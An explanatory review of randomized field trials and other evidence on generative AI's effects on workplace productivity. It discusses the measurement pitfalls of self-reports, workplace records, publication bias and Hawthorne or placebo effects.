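Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. A Copilot licence cut this by 1.29 hours, with a standard error of 0.19. Time in meetings rose by an estimated five minutes a week, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from roughly zero to ten minutes, so Copilot almost certainly didn't reduce meeting time in these firms. Lack of use can't explain this, because workers used Copilot more in the meeting program than in any other.

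Dillon and colleagues think coordination explains the difference. People can change how they deal with their own inbox, but they need their colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting, and for the median worker only about one in eight close colleagues had a licence. Effects weren't significantly different for the half of workers with more licensed colleagues. But even in that group only 37% of close colleagues had the tool, so the trial provides little evidence about what happens when a whole team gets it.

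The average worker with a licence used Copilot in 41% of the weeks, with firm averages ranging from 6.3% to 75%. Dillon and colleagues estimate that regular users, defined as those who used it in at least half the weeks, saved 3.56 hours, or 31% of their email time. Dividing the 1.29 hours saved from access by 3.56 implies that access turned about 36% of workers into regular users.

That division is correct only if regular users account for the entire saving, but more than 90% of the workers with a licence tried Copilot at least once. If the other 64% saved half an hour a week on average, they would account for 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.32 hours of the 1.29, and the saving for regular users would drop to (1.29 − 0.32) / 0.36 = 2.7 hours. The ITT doesn't require an assumption about which workers saved the time.

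Both estimates depend on how Microsoft defines email time in its logs. It counts a gap of up to 15 minutes between two emails as time on email, so someone who merely handles messages in one batch will appear to save time. Copilot users did group their email into fewer sessions, which may explain some of the measured saving.

It isn't clear what people did with the time they saved. They replied to about as many email threads and finished about as many documents as before. About 18 minutes of the weekly saving came from outside working hours, and that part is the most likely to have become free time.

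A workshop makes output easier to judge, at the price of being further from ordinary work. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues report a trial in 2024 with 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble. For one day they worked on ideas for new products. The researchers decided by lottery whether a person worked alone or in a pair, with one technical and one commercial specialist, and whether an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models was available. Expert judges then scored the proposals. These are the results relative to people working alone without AI, in standard deviations of the score:

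- pairs without AI scored 0.24 higher
- individuals with AI scored 0.37 higher
- pairs with AI scored 0.39 higher

One person with the AI assistant did at least as well as two people without it, and took about 16% less time than one person without it. Adding a partner to someone with AI barely raised the average score, although pairs with AI were the most likely to produce a proposal in the top tenth. People with the assistant also reported more enthusiasm and less frustration. The scores reflect judges' opinions of proposals after a day's work, and most product ideas fail later, for reasons a judge may not foresee.

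The trials of coding assistants followed developers through months of ordinary work. Zheyuan Cui, Mert Demirer and colleagues pooled three of them, at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer, with 4,867 developers in all. Developers who used GitHub Copilot completed 26% more pull requests, with a standard error of 10 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 46%. The interval is wide even with thousands of developers because individual output varies so much. The results are now mainly of historical interest because the trials began in 2022 and 2023, when Copilot mostly suggested the next few lines of code.

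*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* reports that less experienced developers took up an AI tool more readily and gained more from it. In 2025, a small trial by the research organization METR found that experienced developers working on code they knew well took longer with AI. Neither result covers developers handing whole tasks to agents, as they do now.

### Customers who bought more

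A firm can randomize its customers instead of its staff. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven experiments that a large cross-border shopping platform ran in different parts of its service between September 2023 and June 2024. The platform randomly chose which customers got the version with generative AI in six experiments, and which products got it in the seventh. It shared sales data for five of the seven.

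| Use of AI | What the control group got | Effect on sales |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | A notice that no help was available | +16.3% |
| Interpreting search queries in Arabic, Japanese and Polish | Basic translation | +2.9% |
| Product descriptions | Human-written text, or none | +2.1% |
| Marketing messages on phones | Human-written messages | +1.6%, not significant |
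| Titles of Google advertisements | Sellers' own titles | −4.5%, not significant |

For the other two uses of AI, Fang and colleagues had only the platform's own figures, without margins of error. Sellers won 15% more disputes over card payments when an AI agent prepared their case, and customers were 5.2% more satisfied when AI translated their live chats.

The size of an effect depends heavily on what AI replaced. The chatbot's 16.3% effect, with an interval from about 5% to 28%, comes from a comparison with no service. In another experiment, customers who got the chatbot with a human agent as backup spent 11.5% more than customers who got only human agents, but the difference is significant only at the 10% level. A shop that already answers its customers' questions would probably see a gain closer to the second figure, if it sees one.

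During the experiments, the platform left prices, other inputs and the rest of each workflow unchanged. A shop can raise its sales by cutting prices, buying more advertising or hiring more staff, but the extra revenue then has a matching cost. Because the platform did none of these, Fang and colleagues can attribute the extra sales to AI and interpret them as productivity, meaning more output from the same non-AI inputs.

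The interpretation holds only in a narrow sense, because the estimates leave out the cost of building and running the AI. Extra orders also require extra goods, so much of each additional dollar may go to manufacturers. In April 2026 the paper was still titled *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (2026). By June the title used "sales productivity" instead, which fits the evidence better. Fang and colleagues calculate that AI added about $5 in sales per customer a year. That figure is the sum of the four positive estimates, including one that isn't statistically significant, and leaves out the negative one.

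Fixed prices also rule out cheaper goods as the reason customers spent more. The chatbot raised the share of customers who bought anything by 21.7%, while the average buyer spent 4.5% less, a drop that may be due to chance. Together, these changes produce the 16% rise in sales (1.217 × 0.955 ≈ 1.16). Some new buyers may have found a product they wanted, and fluent text may have persuaded others to buy. Fang and colleagues can't separate the two and warn that higher sales don't necessarily leave customers better off. Some sales may also have come at the expense of rivals.

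They therefore checked returns and product ratings, and neither got worse. Returns fell by 3.9% with the AI descriptions and by 11.4% with the AI messages. This is somewhat reassuring, but only buyers can return or rate a product, and AI changed who bought. The buyers in the two groups may therefore differ, even though the lottery made the groups of customers comparable. If the new descriptions mainly won over careful shoppers who seldom return anything, the return rate would fall even if nobody was happier with a purchase.

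### Startups that already had AI

In the trials so far, the control group went without the tool or saw a version without it. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports a trial that gave AI to both groups. It covered 515 startups in an online programme for young companies that the business school INSEAD began in September 2025. Every firm received credits for AI services, access to leading models and technical training (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*). A random half also attended workshops on how other companies had reorganized their work around AI, and the other half attended ones on general business practice.

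The trial therefore estimates the effect of information about where to use AI, among firms that already have it. It can't measure how much AI itself is worth to a startup, because every group had access to it.

In *Redesigning Workflows for AI*, firms in the AI workshops reported 44% more uses of AI than the control group (8.8 against 6.1, according to Nielsen). They also completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers, and had 1.9 times as much revenue. They wanted 39.5% less outside capital, and their demand for labour did not change.

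Some of these results are much more certain than others. Buteau, in *ai adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, reports a difference in paying customers of 11 percentage points between groups of 255 and 260 firms. With groups of that size, the margin of error is roughly 8 points either way, so the effect is probably real but could be small.

The effect on revenue is much less certain because the gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above. A tenth of the treated group is about 25 firms, so a few lucky startups could account for much of the ratio. The trial's registration, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025), lists the number of AI uses and whether the firm still exists six months after the programme as primary outcomes, and the amount of revenue as a secondary one. Survival will be a better measure of lasting success than ten weeks of revenue.

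Founders reported their own revenue in weekly surveys, as thinkingaides notes in *The Mapping Problem*. They were competing for investment at the time, which gave both groups a reason to be optimistic. The bias cancels out if both groups exaggerated equally, but founders who had just spent weeks hearing how AI transforms companies may have exaggerated more.

The fall in capital is even weaker evidence, because the researchers measured how much founders expected to raise, not how much they raised or needed. Nielsen describes one of the workshop's case studies, about a company that used AI to delay raising outside money until very late. Hearing this story may have led founders to plan on raising less, even if AI had not made their own firms cheaper to run.

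Buteau also reports an estimate that each additional use of AI raised revenue by 26%. This spreads the same revenue result over the 2.7 additional uses in treated firms, since a 26% increase compounded 2.7 times multiplies revenue by about 1.9. The estimate is valid only if the workshops raised revenue solely by adding uses of AI. A founder who learned to sell a service before building the software might have earned more without any additional use, so the workshops are a poor instrument.

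An earlier trial with small-business owners in Kenya did randomize access. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, some of the owners got a business adviser built on GPT-4. According to the review *AI and jobs*, the trial included 640 owners and found no overall effect, but revenue rose 15% at businesses that had been doing well and fell 8% at those that had been struggling. Perhaps the results differed from the startups' because the Kenyan owners lacked similar guidance, but comparing the two trials can't establish this. The models were two years apart, and a shop in Kenya has little in common with a software startup that pitches to investors.

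### How far the trials reach

| Trial | What the lottery decided | Length | Take-up | Outcome closest to welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 2024 | Access for agents | 4 weeks | 28.7% of an agent's chats on an average day | Customers returning with the same problem: no change |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2023–24 | Access for office workers | 6 months | 41% of weeks | Email outside working hours: 18 minutes a week less |
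| Online retail, 2023–24 | Which version customers or products got | 1 day to 2 months | Automatic, except for phone messages (about 40%) | Returns and ratings: no worse |
| Procter & Gamble, 2024 | AI, and a partner | 1 day | Built into the workshop | Participants' reported mood: better |
| Coding assistants, 2022–23 | Access for developers | Several months | Partial | None; the main outcome was completed pull requests |
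| Startups, 2025 | Information about using AI | 10 weeks | 2.7 additional uses per firm | Founders' reported revenue: 1.9 times as high |

The percentages in these trials can't be ranked against one another because the trials differed in how much people used the tools. The 1.1% reduction in chat length at Alibaba is the effect of offering a tool that agents mostly ignored. The retail customers couldn't decline a better search function, so the effect of the offer and the effect of use are the same. Use was nearly universal at the Procter & Gamble workshop because participants were there to use the assistant, which makes it the least informative design about what happens when a firm buys licences and leaves people to get on with their work.

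Within the same trial, outcomes closer to welfare tended to change less than other outcomes. At Alibaba, speed and ratings improved but repeat contacts didn't. Only about a quarter of the time that Copilot users saved on email was during evenings and weekends. None of these trials has pay or health as a main outcome. The effect on startups' revenue was larger, but that result depends the most on a few firms and on what founders chose to report.

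None of the recent trials lasted more than six months, and reorganizing a company usually takes longer. Trials this short will miss any effects that appear later, such as managers cutting meetings because everyone can read a summary, or agents forgetting how to diagnose a problem unaided. Alibaba lost the chance to measure such effects when it switched the assistant on for all its agents on 20 February 2024, the day after its trial ended, and kept no hold-out group.

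## Can self-reports and workplace records be trusted as outcomes?

A lottery makes two groups of workers comparable, but it can't correct an outcome that people or software record differently in each group. The founders in the startup trial, for instance, reported their own revenue. Researchers rarely check such reports. METR knows of only one study in which workers estimated how much AI had sped them up and a field experiment measured the speedup for the same people.

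### Developers who felt faster and were slower

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers who contribute to large open-source projects for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

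The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed. Allowing AI made tasks take 19% longer, and METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The raw averages differ by 34%, but the AI group happened to get slightly harder tasks, and the main estimate adjusts for this using forecasts made before the coin toss. In the analysed screen recordings, developers didn't use AI in about a sixth of the tasks where it was allowed, so the 19% is an intention-to-treat (ITT) estimate.

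Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, AI had increased their time by 19%. Experts in economics and machine learning, whom the researchers paid more for accurate forecasts, had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively.

The slowdown was measured in 16 people working on code they knew well, with the AI tools of February to June 2025. METR believes developers had become faster with AI by early 2026, although its later experiment lost many participants and tasks because people didn't want to work without AI. The misjudgement is of more lasting interest because its likely causes aren't specific to those tools.

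The developers also self-reported the time each task took. But they were reporting something that had happened, and the researchers could compare many of the answers with screen recordings. The developers went wrong when they had to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

### Why people misjudge what AI saves them

These developers could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. But someone who has just finished a task with AI can't observe how long it would have taken without it.

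The recordings may show why the developers were misled. With AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. If typing is what feels like work, typing less can feel like saving time. Some developers also said that AI made the work take less effort, which is a real benefit but separate from saving time. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and people may more easily remember the one that solved a problem than the several they threw away.

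People also change what they do once they have AI. Suppose a researcher spends five hours with an AI agent on a dashboard that would have taken 50 hours by hand. The researcher can truthfully report working ten times as fast, but without AI would have spent those five hours on something else. If that would have been just as useful, the gain is zero.

METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When METR asked about the value of the work, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

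Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven respondents who reported gains of ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. It could see published work from two of them and judged that both had overstated their gains. Still, most of the experiments are older than the surveys, so better tools may explain part of the difference in results.

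Replacing the survey with computer logs doesn't solve the problem if the logs cover only the tasks people chose to give to AI. METR (2026) analysed transcripts from seven of its technical staff who used Claude Code in January 2026, and estimated that the agent cut the time for those tasks by a factor of 1.5 to 13. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the true gain, for the same reason as in the dashboard example.

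Governments have relied heavily on reported time savings. In late 2024, Britain's Government Digital Service ran a three-month trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot with 20,000 public employees (*Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, 2025). ITPro's *Civil servants started using Microsoft Copilot to speed up admin tasks* reported that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day. A ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website (2025) said the trial had used "a robust methodology", but Microsoft, which sells the product, more accurately calls it a "user perception study".

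The Department for Work and Pensions surveyed 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users in its own six-month trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Including non-users provides a comparison group, which is an improvement on surveying users alone. Markson's *Copilot trial* (2026) reports a saving of 19 minutes a day. But Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction* notes that the department didn't assign licences at random and had no data from before the trial. People who are quick with new software may have been more likely both to get a licence and to report high efficiency.

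Savings of this size could be real. In the large lottery with the same product, workers saved about 15 minutes per working day on email but didn't finish more documents. Britain's Department for Business and Trade gave Copilot to 1,000 staff and found that it saved most of them time, but Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) reports that the evaluation found no evidence of higher productivity.

### Overstating and hiding AI use

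Workers may also exaggerate how much they use a tool, both to please the manager who paid for it and because their employer may punish low use or reward high use. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt AI tools, according to He and colleagues. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a press report that a dashboard at Meta ranked employees by how much AI they used, which rewards people for running the tool whether or not they need it.

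In other workplaces, employees have an incentive to hide their AI use. They may be breaking a rule against public chatbots, worry about looking less skilled, or expect a heavier workload if the boss learns that a report now takes an hour. Managers can't easily tell when employees use AI. *Evaluation findings*, from the Australian government's Copilot trial, reports that 61% of the managers surveyed could not confidently identify work done with the tool.

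Hidden use makes a tool look less effective than it is. If an assistant adds two tasks a day and a quarter of the supposed non-users have one, the measured gap between users and non-users is 1.5 tasks a day instead of 2. Murphy-Hill and colleagues warn that this affects studies that detect AI use from traces in public code, since a developer who removes the traces counts as a non-user. Even in the METR trial, where developers knew they might be recorded, the researchers found three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 recordings.

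### When the tool changes the record

Company records don't depend on memory, but an AI tool can change what goes into them. For example, a software team might deliver ten features a month with or without a coding agent. If the agent led it to split each feature into two pull requests, write longer code, and fix more mistakes afterwards, its records would show more pull requests and more code even though it delivered no more features.

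| One month's work | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Features delivered | 10 | 10 |
| Pull requests for those features | 10 | 20 |
| Pull requests that fix mistakes in them | 2 | 4 |
| Total merged pull requests | 12 | 24 |
| Average lines per pull request | 100 | 120 |
| Total lines of code | 1,200 | 2,880 |

Merged pull requests have doubled and lines of code have risen by 140%, while customers receive exactly what they received before.

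Counting pull requests rewards small, frequent ones, as Murphy-Hill and colleagues point out, so researchers often check whether pull requests became smaller. At the company with the doubling target, He and colleagues found that the median size rose from 35 to 61 lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points. This is evidence against developers having split their work into smaller pull requests, but weaker evidence that they produced more, because AI-written code can be longer for the same job. In the METR trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more lines per hour of forecast work. The average pull request also grew in the invented team.

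The mix of work at that company is also hard to interpret. The level of AI use reached by April 2026 multiplied the number of pull requests for new features by an estimated 2.1 and the number for bug fixes by an estimated 2.6. The researchers can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones introduced by the AI's code.

Meanwhile, a merged pull request became weaker evidence that a person had checked the code. Over the study, the share reviewed by colleagues fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%, as automated reviewers took over much of the checking. Merged changes were no more likely to be undone later, which suggests that quality did not suddenly collapse, but slower damage, such as code that is harder to maintain, wouldn't show up in that measure. He and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that when a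 measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

The measured effect of an AI tool can depend largely on which record an evaluator uses. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65%, and releases (finished versions for users) by 20%. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose overall, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller gains at later stages to work that people still do, such as review. The adopters weren't a random group, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the estimated percentage increase in lines of code is 37 times the increase in releases.

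Problems may also appear in records that nobody chose as an outcome. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. By May 2026 individual output was still higher with AI, but review times, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than output.

Customer ratings have a different weakness, since most customers may not leave one. Suppose 50 of an agent's customers are pleased and would give five stars, and 50 are annoyed and would give one. Ten from each group leave a rating, so the average is 3. An AI assistant then adds a friendly closing line that asks for feedback, and 20 of the pleased customers respond. The average rises to 3.67, although the same 50 customers are still annoyed. The ratings gain at Alibaba may not have come about this way, but the possibility is one reason to give weight to the unchanged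 number of customers who came back with the same problem.

AI can alter written notes even more easily. If a support agent used to type "refund requested" and an assistant now drafts a paragraph with a diagnosis and next steps, any quality score based on the notes will go up. In a clinic, software that records every complaint a patient mentions can make patients look sicker or their care look more thorough, so researchers also need to find out how the patients fared.

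### Unpublished results and a disowned paper

Even if every study measured its outcome well, the published studies could give a false picture. Suppose many firms test a tool that raises output by 5%, and each trial has a standard error of 5 percentage points. An estimate has to be at least 9.8% to count as a statistically significant gain, and about one trial in six will reach that. If only those trials are published, their average estimate will be about 12%, more than twice the true effect. This much noise is realistic, since the pooled trials of coding assistants had a standard error of 10 percentage points. Nobody can tell from the published studies alone how many disappointing ones are missing.

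Companies have more control than universities over which AI rollouts get studied, because they own the data and decide who may use it. A firm whose pilot failed has little reason to invite researchers in. Even when a firm does grant access, outsiders may not be able to check the results fully. For example, He and colleagues have published their analysis code, but the company's records are confidential, so outsiders can inspect the calculations but not repeat them. Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that working for Microsoft may have shaped their questions, design and interpretation.

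The most serious failure came from a paper whose data nobody else had verified. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described a randomized rollout of an AI tool to 1,018 scientists at an unnamed American materials company. The paper reported gains of 44% in new materials, 39% in patents and 17% in product prototypes, according to The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* Prominent economists praised the paper, and a witness cited it in testimony to Congress.

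In January 2025 the computer scientist Charles Elkan wrote to two of those economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, to question the paper's integrity. They took the matter to MIT. That May, *Assuring an accurate research record* (MIT, 2025) stated that the university had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT also asked for the paper to be withdrawn, and Acemoglu and Autor said that nobody should rely on its findings.

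In the *Wall Street Journal* article *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, Dugan and Lahart report that Toner-Rodgers admitted to other students that he had faked the agreement to use the data, but maintained that the data were real. Corning and 3M, two of the few companies that might fit the description, told the newspaper that they had not run the experiment or shared data.

Someone other than the author could have found out whether the experiment took place with one call to the company. The original records would have shown how many teams there were, which was unclear because the number was 421 in a draft from April 2024 and 221 in one from September. A reader who knew the company's name could also have compared the claimed rise in patents with public patent filings.

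Merely sharing a data file would have achieved much less, because a forger can build a file that reproduces every table in a paper, and a journal that reran the code would find nothing wrong. Reviewers have to be able to trace at least some of the data to the organization that produced it, even if a confidentiality agreement prevents any of it from being published.

### Outcomes the tool can't change

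The safest outcome is one that the tool can change only by doing the job better. A refund that reaches the customer's bank account is a better measure than a case marked as solved, and features that customers use are a better measure than lines of code. Becker and colleagues had developers define their tasks before random assignment, so nobody could raise the count by splitting a task in two. Developers could still do more or less within a task, as the extra lines of code suggest.

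Some outcomes, such as the quality of a report, need human judgement. The graders should not know which reports involved AI. Removing names and standardizing the layout helps, though the writing style may still reveal AI use. An evaluator can test this by asking the graders to guess which reports involved AI. If they do no better than chance, the blinding has worked. Australian managers had difficulty spotting work done with Copilot, which makes hidden use hard to detect but also suggests that blinding is often feasible.

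An audit can check records that are too numerous to grade in full. Suppose a company's system shows that agents with an assistant solved 80% of their cases and agents without it solved 70%. The evaluator draws 400 cases at random from each group, including those marked as unsolved, and has someone who doesn't know which group a case came from ask the customer whether the problem was solved. If 60% of customers in both groups say it was, the assistant has changed how cases are recorded without improving the service. With samples of this size, the margin of error for the difference is about 7 percentage points, so the audit could distinguish a gain of 10 points from no gain. Customers who don't answer can bias the result, so the evaluator has to check that response rates are similar in both groups and, where possible, look up what happened in payment or delivery records.

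## How much of a gain comes from being watched or from expecting one?

An audit can confirm that agents with an AI assistant solved more cases, but it can't show that the assistant was the reason. The agents may have been responding to being watched, or to believing they had better equipment. People often call both of these a Hawthorne effect, after a factory where, according to many textbooks, almost any change made the staff work faster.

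### What happened at the Hawthorne plant

Between 1924 and 1927, engineers at the Hawthorne Works, Western Electric's telephone equipment factory near Chicago, tested whether brighter light raised output. They varied the lighting in three rooms where women assembled relays and wound coils. In the textbook version, output rose after every change, even a return to poor light, because the women were responding to the attention.

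Nobody had properly analysed the data from the Hawthorne lighting experiments, and most experts thought they no longer existed. Levitt and List (2009), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, found them in archives in Milwaukee and Boston but did not see the famous pattern in them. New lighting always started on a Monday, and output rose sharply from Saturday to those Mondays. But it rose just as much on Mondays when the lighting stayed the same, because Saturday output was always very low.

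The experiments continued into a second year in only one of the three rooms, where output peaked at about 20% above its original level. Output also rose in the other two rooms, where the experiments had stopped, which weakens the case that attention caused the gain. It then fell in all three rooms over the summer, as it had the year before.

Levitt and List estimate that output was 3 to 4% higher during the Hawthorne lighting experiments than before them, after allowing for light, weather and a general trend. The difference disappears when they compare only days in the same room and month. That comparison would reveal a jump in output when experiments started or stopped, but not a gradual response to months of attention, so a small Hawthorne effect remains possible.

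McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014), in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, found 19 studies designed to measure the effect, eight of them randomized trials. They argue in their subtitle that "new concepts are needed". In AI trials too, the term "Hawthorne effect" covers several mechanisms that need different remedies.

### Observation, eagerness to please, expectation, novelty and rivalry

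Suppose a call centre gives half its agents an AI assistant. These agents may behave differently because they are being watched. They may also show a demand effect, which means they guess what the researchers hope to find and try to provide it, for instance by praising the tool in a survey. Agents who believe that the tool helps may become more confident or persistent, which is a placebo effect. Novelty can also make a dull job more interesting for a few weeks.

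The agents without the assistant may react too. Some try harder to show that they don't need it, which is called the John Henry effect after the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. Others lose heart because they were left out.

Reactions to being watched or to expecting a gain can bias a trial, depending on who has them. Suppose agents normally solve 10 cases a day, the assistant adds 1, and knowing that researchers are watching adds 1 more.

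| Who is watched | Agents with the assistant | Agents without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Both groups | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| Only those with the assistant | 12 | 10 | 2 |

The extra case that comes from being watched cancels out if researchers watch both groups, because it raises both groups' results equally. But if they train, visit and interview only the agents with the assistant, half of the measured gain comes from the researchers' attention.

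A 2015 trial put posters and pamphlets about flu vaccination in doctors' waiting rooms. *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* (Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues, 2022) reports that vaccination rose in both groups of the trial while public data showed a fall. The rise may have been a Hawthorne effect, caused by taking part in the trial. If so, the comparison between the groups was still sound, but in a before-and-after study the rise would have looked like an effect of the posters.

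The effect of being watched cancels exactly only if it is the same with and without the tool. If agents check suggestions more carefully when someone is watching, the assistant might add 1.5 cases in the trial and only 1 afterwards. Agents who don't get the tool may also react to being left out, and that reaction doesn't cancel. If nobody is watching and these agents slip from 10 cases to 9.5, the estimated gain rises from 1 to 1.5. If they push themselves to 10.5, it falls to 0.5.

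If trust in an assistant makes people work better for years, the firm that deploys it gets a real benefit, even though it's a placebo effect. But a cheaper product with the same label might provide it too, and it could disappear if people lose that trust.

### Experiments with AI that wasn't there

Researchers can isolate the effect of expectation by telling people that AI is helping them when it isn't. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 students clicked on targets with an ordinary office mouse that was described to them in three ways: as having no support, as using a predictive AI to smooth their movements, and as using an AI that read their body signals through a sensor. The mouse worked identically each time. Expected performance rose from 3.6 on a seven-point scale to about 5.6 with either fictitious AI,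 but the students weren't significantly faster or more accurate, and they didn't rate the work as easier. Many still said in interviews that the mouse had felt smoother or quicker, and none suspected they had been deceived.

The sample was big enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one. The expectation scores may also contain a demand effect, because people who have just heard about a clever new system can easily tell which answer the researchers want when they are asked how they will do with it.

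Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, ran two online experiments with word puzzles. In the first, which recruited 369 people, some were told that an AI was adjusting the difficulty to their mistakes, or to their heart rate and expression read through a webcam. In the second, 100 people tried the puzzles with and without the sham webcam system. People who thought they had AI help generally expected to do better and rated their performance higher afterwards, though in the first experiment this was clear only for the system that supposedly tracked mistakes. Neither experiment found an effect on the number of errors.

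In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) told 64 people that an AI was adapting the pace of a letter-recognition task to their stress, though there was no AI. People did slightly better when they were told the AI was on, responding in 604 milliseconds instead of 611 and getting 90.1% right instead of 89.4%. Even those who had read that the AI would make them worse expected to do better with it.

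This is weak evidence that belief improves performance. The gain in speed is about 1%, while practice made people 23 milliseconds faster between the first and second halves. By the effect size Kloft and colleagues report, the difference is only about one standard error from zero if each person counts as one observation. Only 27 of the 64 participants said afterwards that they had fully believed in the AI, but the others showed the same pattern, which is odd if belief was the cause.

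Expectation can also change behaviour without improving it. Aalto University's *Blind trust in enhancement technologies encourages risk taking* describes 27 people playing a card game while believing an AI-controlled device was improving their thinking. Most thought it had helped, and they took greater risks.

The sham-AI experiments suggest that expectation inflates people's reports much more than their performance, so it would be a serious problem for a survey of time saved and a smaller one for a log of completed cases. But participants worked for only minutes or an hour, on tasks that leave little room for extra effort. A placebo effect at work could be larger, because employees can skip a break or stay late for a project they believe in. It could also fade as months of real use show them what the tool can do.

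One trial tested the effect of patients' beliefs over nine weeks. In *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026) randomly varied both who wrote the feedback in an online therapy course and who patients thought had written it. Half of the 176 patients who received feedback got messages drafted by an AI and checked by a psychologist, and half got messages from a human therapist. Within each half, some patients were told the truth about who wrote their feedback and some weren't.

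Before treatment, people rated the therapy as less credible with AI feedback. Yet patients who were told that an AI was writing to them ended up 0.7 points better on a 68-point anxiety scale than those told it was a human, with a 95% interval from 5.5 points better to 4.1 points worse. The researchers had chosen 3.3 points as the margin for a meaningful difference between AI and human feedback, so the trial can't rule out an important effect of belief in either direction. The deception only partly worked. On a scale from 0 (certainly an AI) to 100 (certainly a human), patients told "human" averaged 46.5 and those told "AI" averaged 26.5.

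An AI label can also make work less appealing. Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, showed more than 3,600 Americans and Dutch people the same health slogans, credited to either an AI or a professional. The AI label made the task feel less meaningful and affected how much effort people were willing to contribute. Evaluators therefore can't assume that expectations always make AI look better. High expectations also didn't prevent a slowdown among the programmers in METR's trial.

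### Alibaba's agents who never used the assistant

Access to a tool might change behaviour through attention or excitement, even among people who never use it. To test this, Ni and colleagues compared Alibaba agents who had access but never sent a suggestion with agents who had no access. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the estimates are much more informative for some outcomes than for others.

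| Outcome | Effect of access, all agents | Estimate for agents who never used it | 95% interval for that estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | −7.9% | +1.0% | −2.7% to +4.8% |
| Length of chat | −1.1% | −0.8% | −2.3% to +0.8% |
| Customer rating (points) | +0.042 | +0.039 | −0.02 to +0.10 |

Agents who had access to the assistant but never used it didn't identify problems any faster, and the interval excludes a fall of more than about 3% in the time they took. If access alone had the same effect on everyone, it could explain at most about a third of the 7.9% fall.

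For ratings, the test is inconclusive. The estimate for agents who never used the tool is 0.039 points, almost as large as the effect of access on all agents, but it would have needed to be about 0.06 to be statistically significant. If access alone raised every agent's rating by 0.039 points, only 0.003 points would be left for use of the suggestions. The estimated effect of using them in every chat would then fall from 0.184 points to 0.003 / 0.228, or about 0.01. Nothing suggests that this happened, but a nonsignificant result doesn't rule it out.

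The agents who ignored the assistant are also a poor guide to the rest. Lighter users had generally been in the job longer, had higher ratings and handled more chats at once. People who expect little from a tool are probably less likely to use it and less likely to have a placebo response, so the test could miss a placebo effect among enthusiasts. The lottery doesn't make this comparison fair either, because nobody knows which agents in the control group would have ignored the assistant.

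Even a clear effect would have been ambiguous, because Alibaba recorded use only when an agent sent a suggestion, with or without edits. An agent who read a suggestion and typed a similar reply counted as a non-user, even though the assistant had helped.

### What a lasting gain says about novelty

At Microsoft, the rise in merged pull requests among users of coding agents lasted throughout the nearly four months studied, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues conclude that it wasn't merely a novelty effect. This is evidence against a novelty effect that fades within a few weeks. But some of the earlier studies they cite found large initial gains that faded after a few months, so their study may have ended too soon to see a similar decline.

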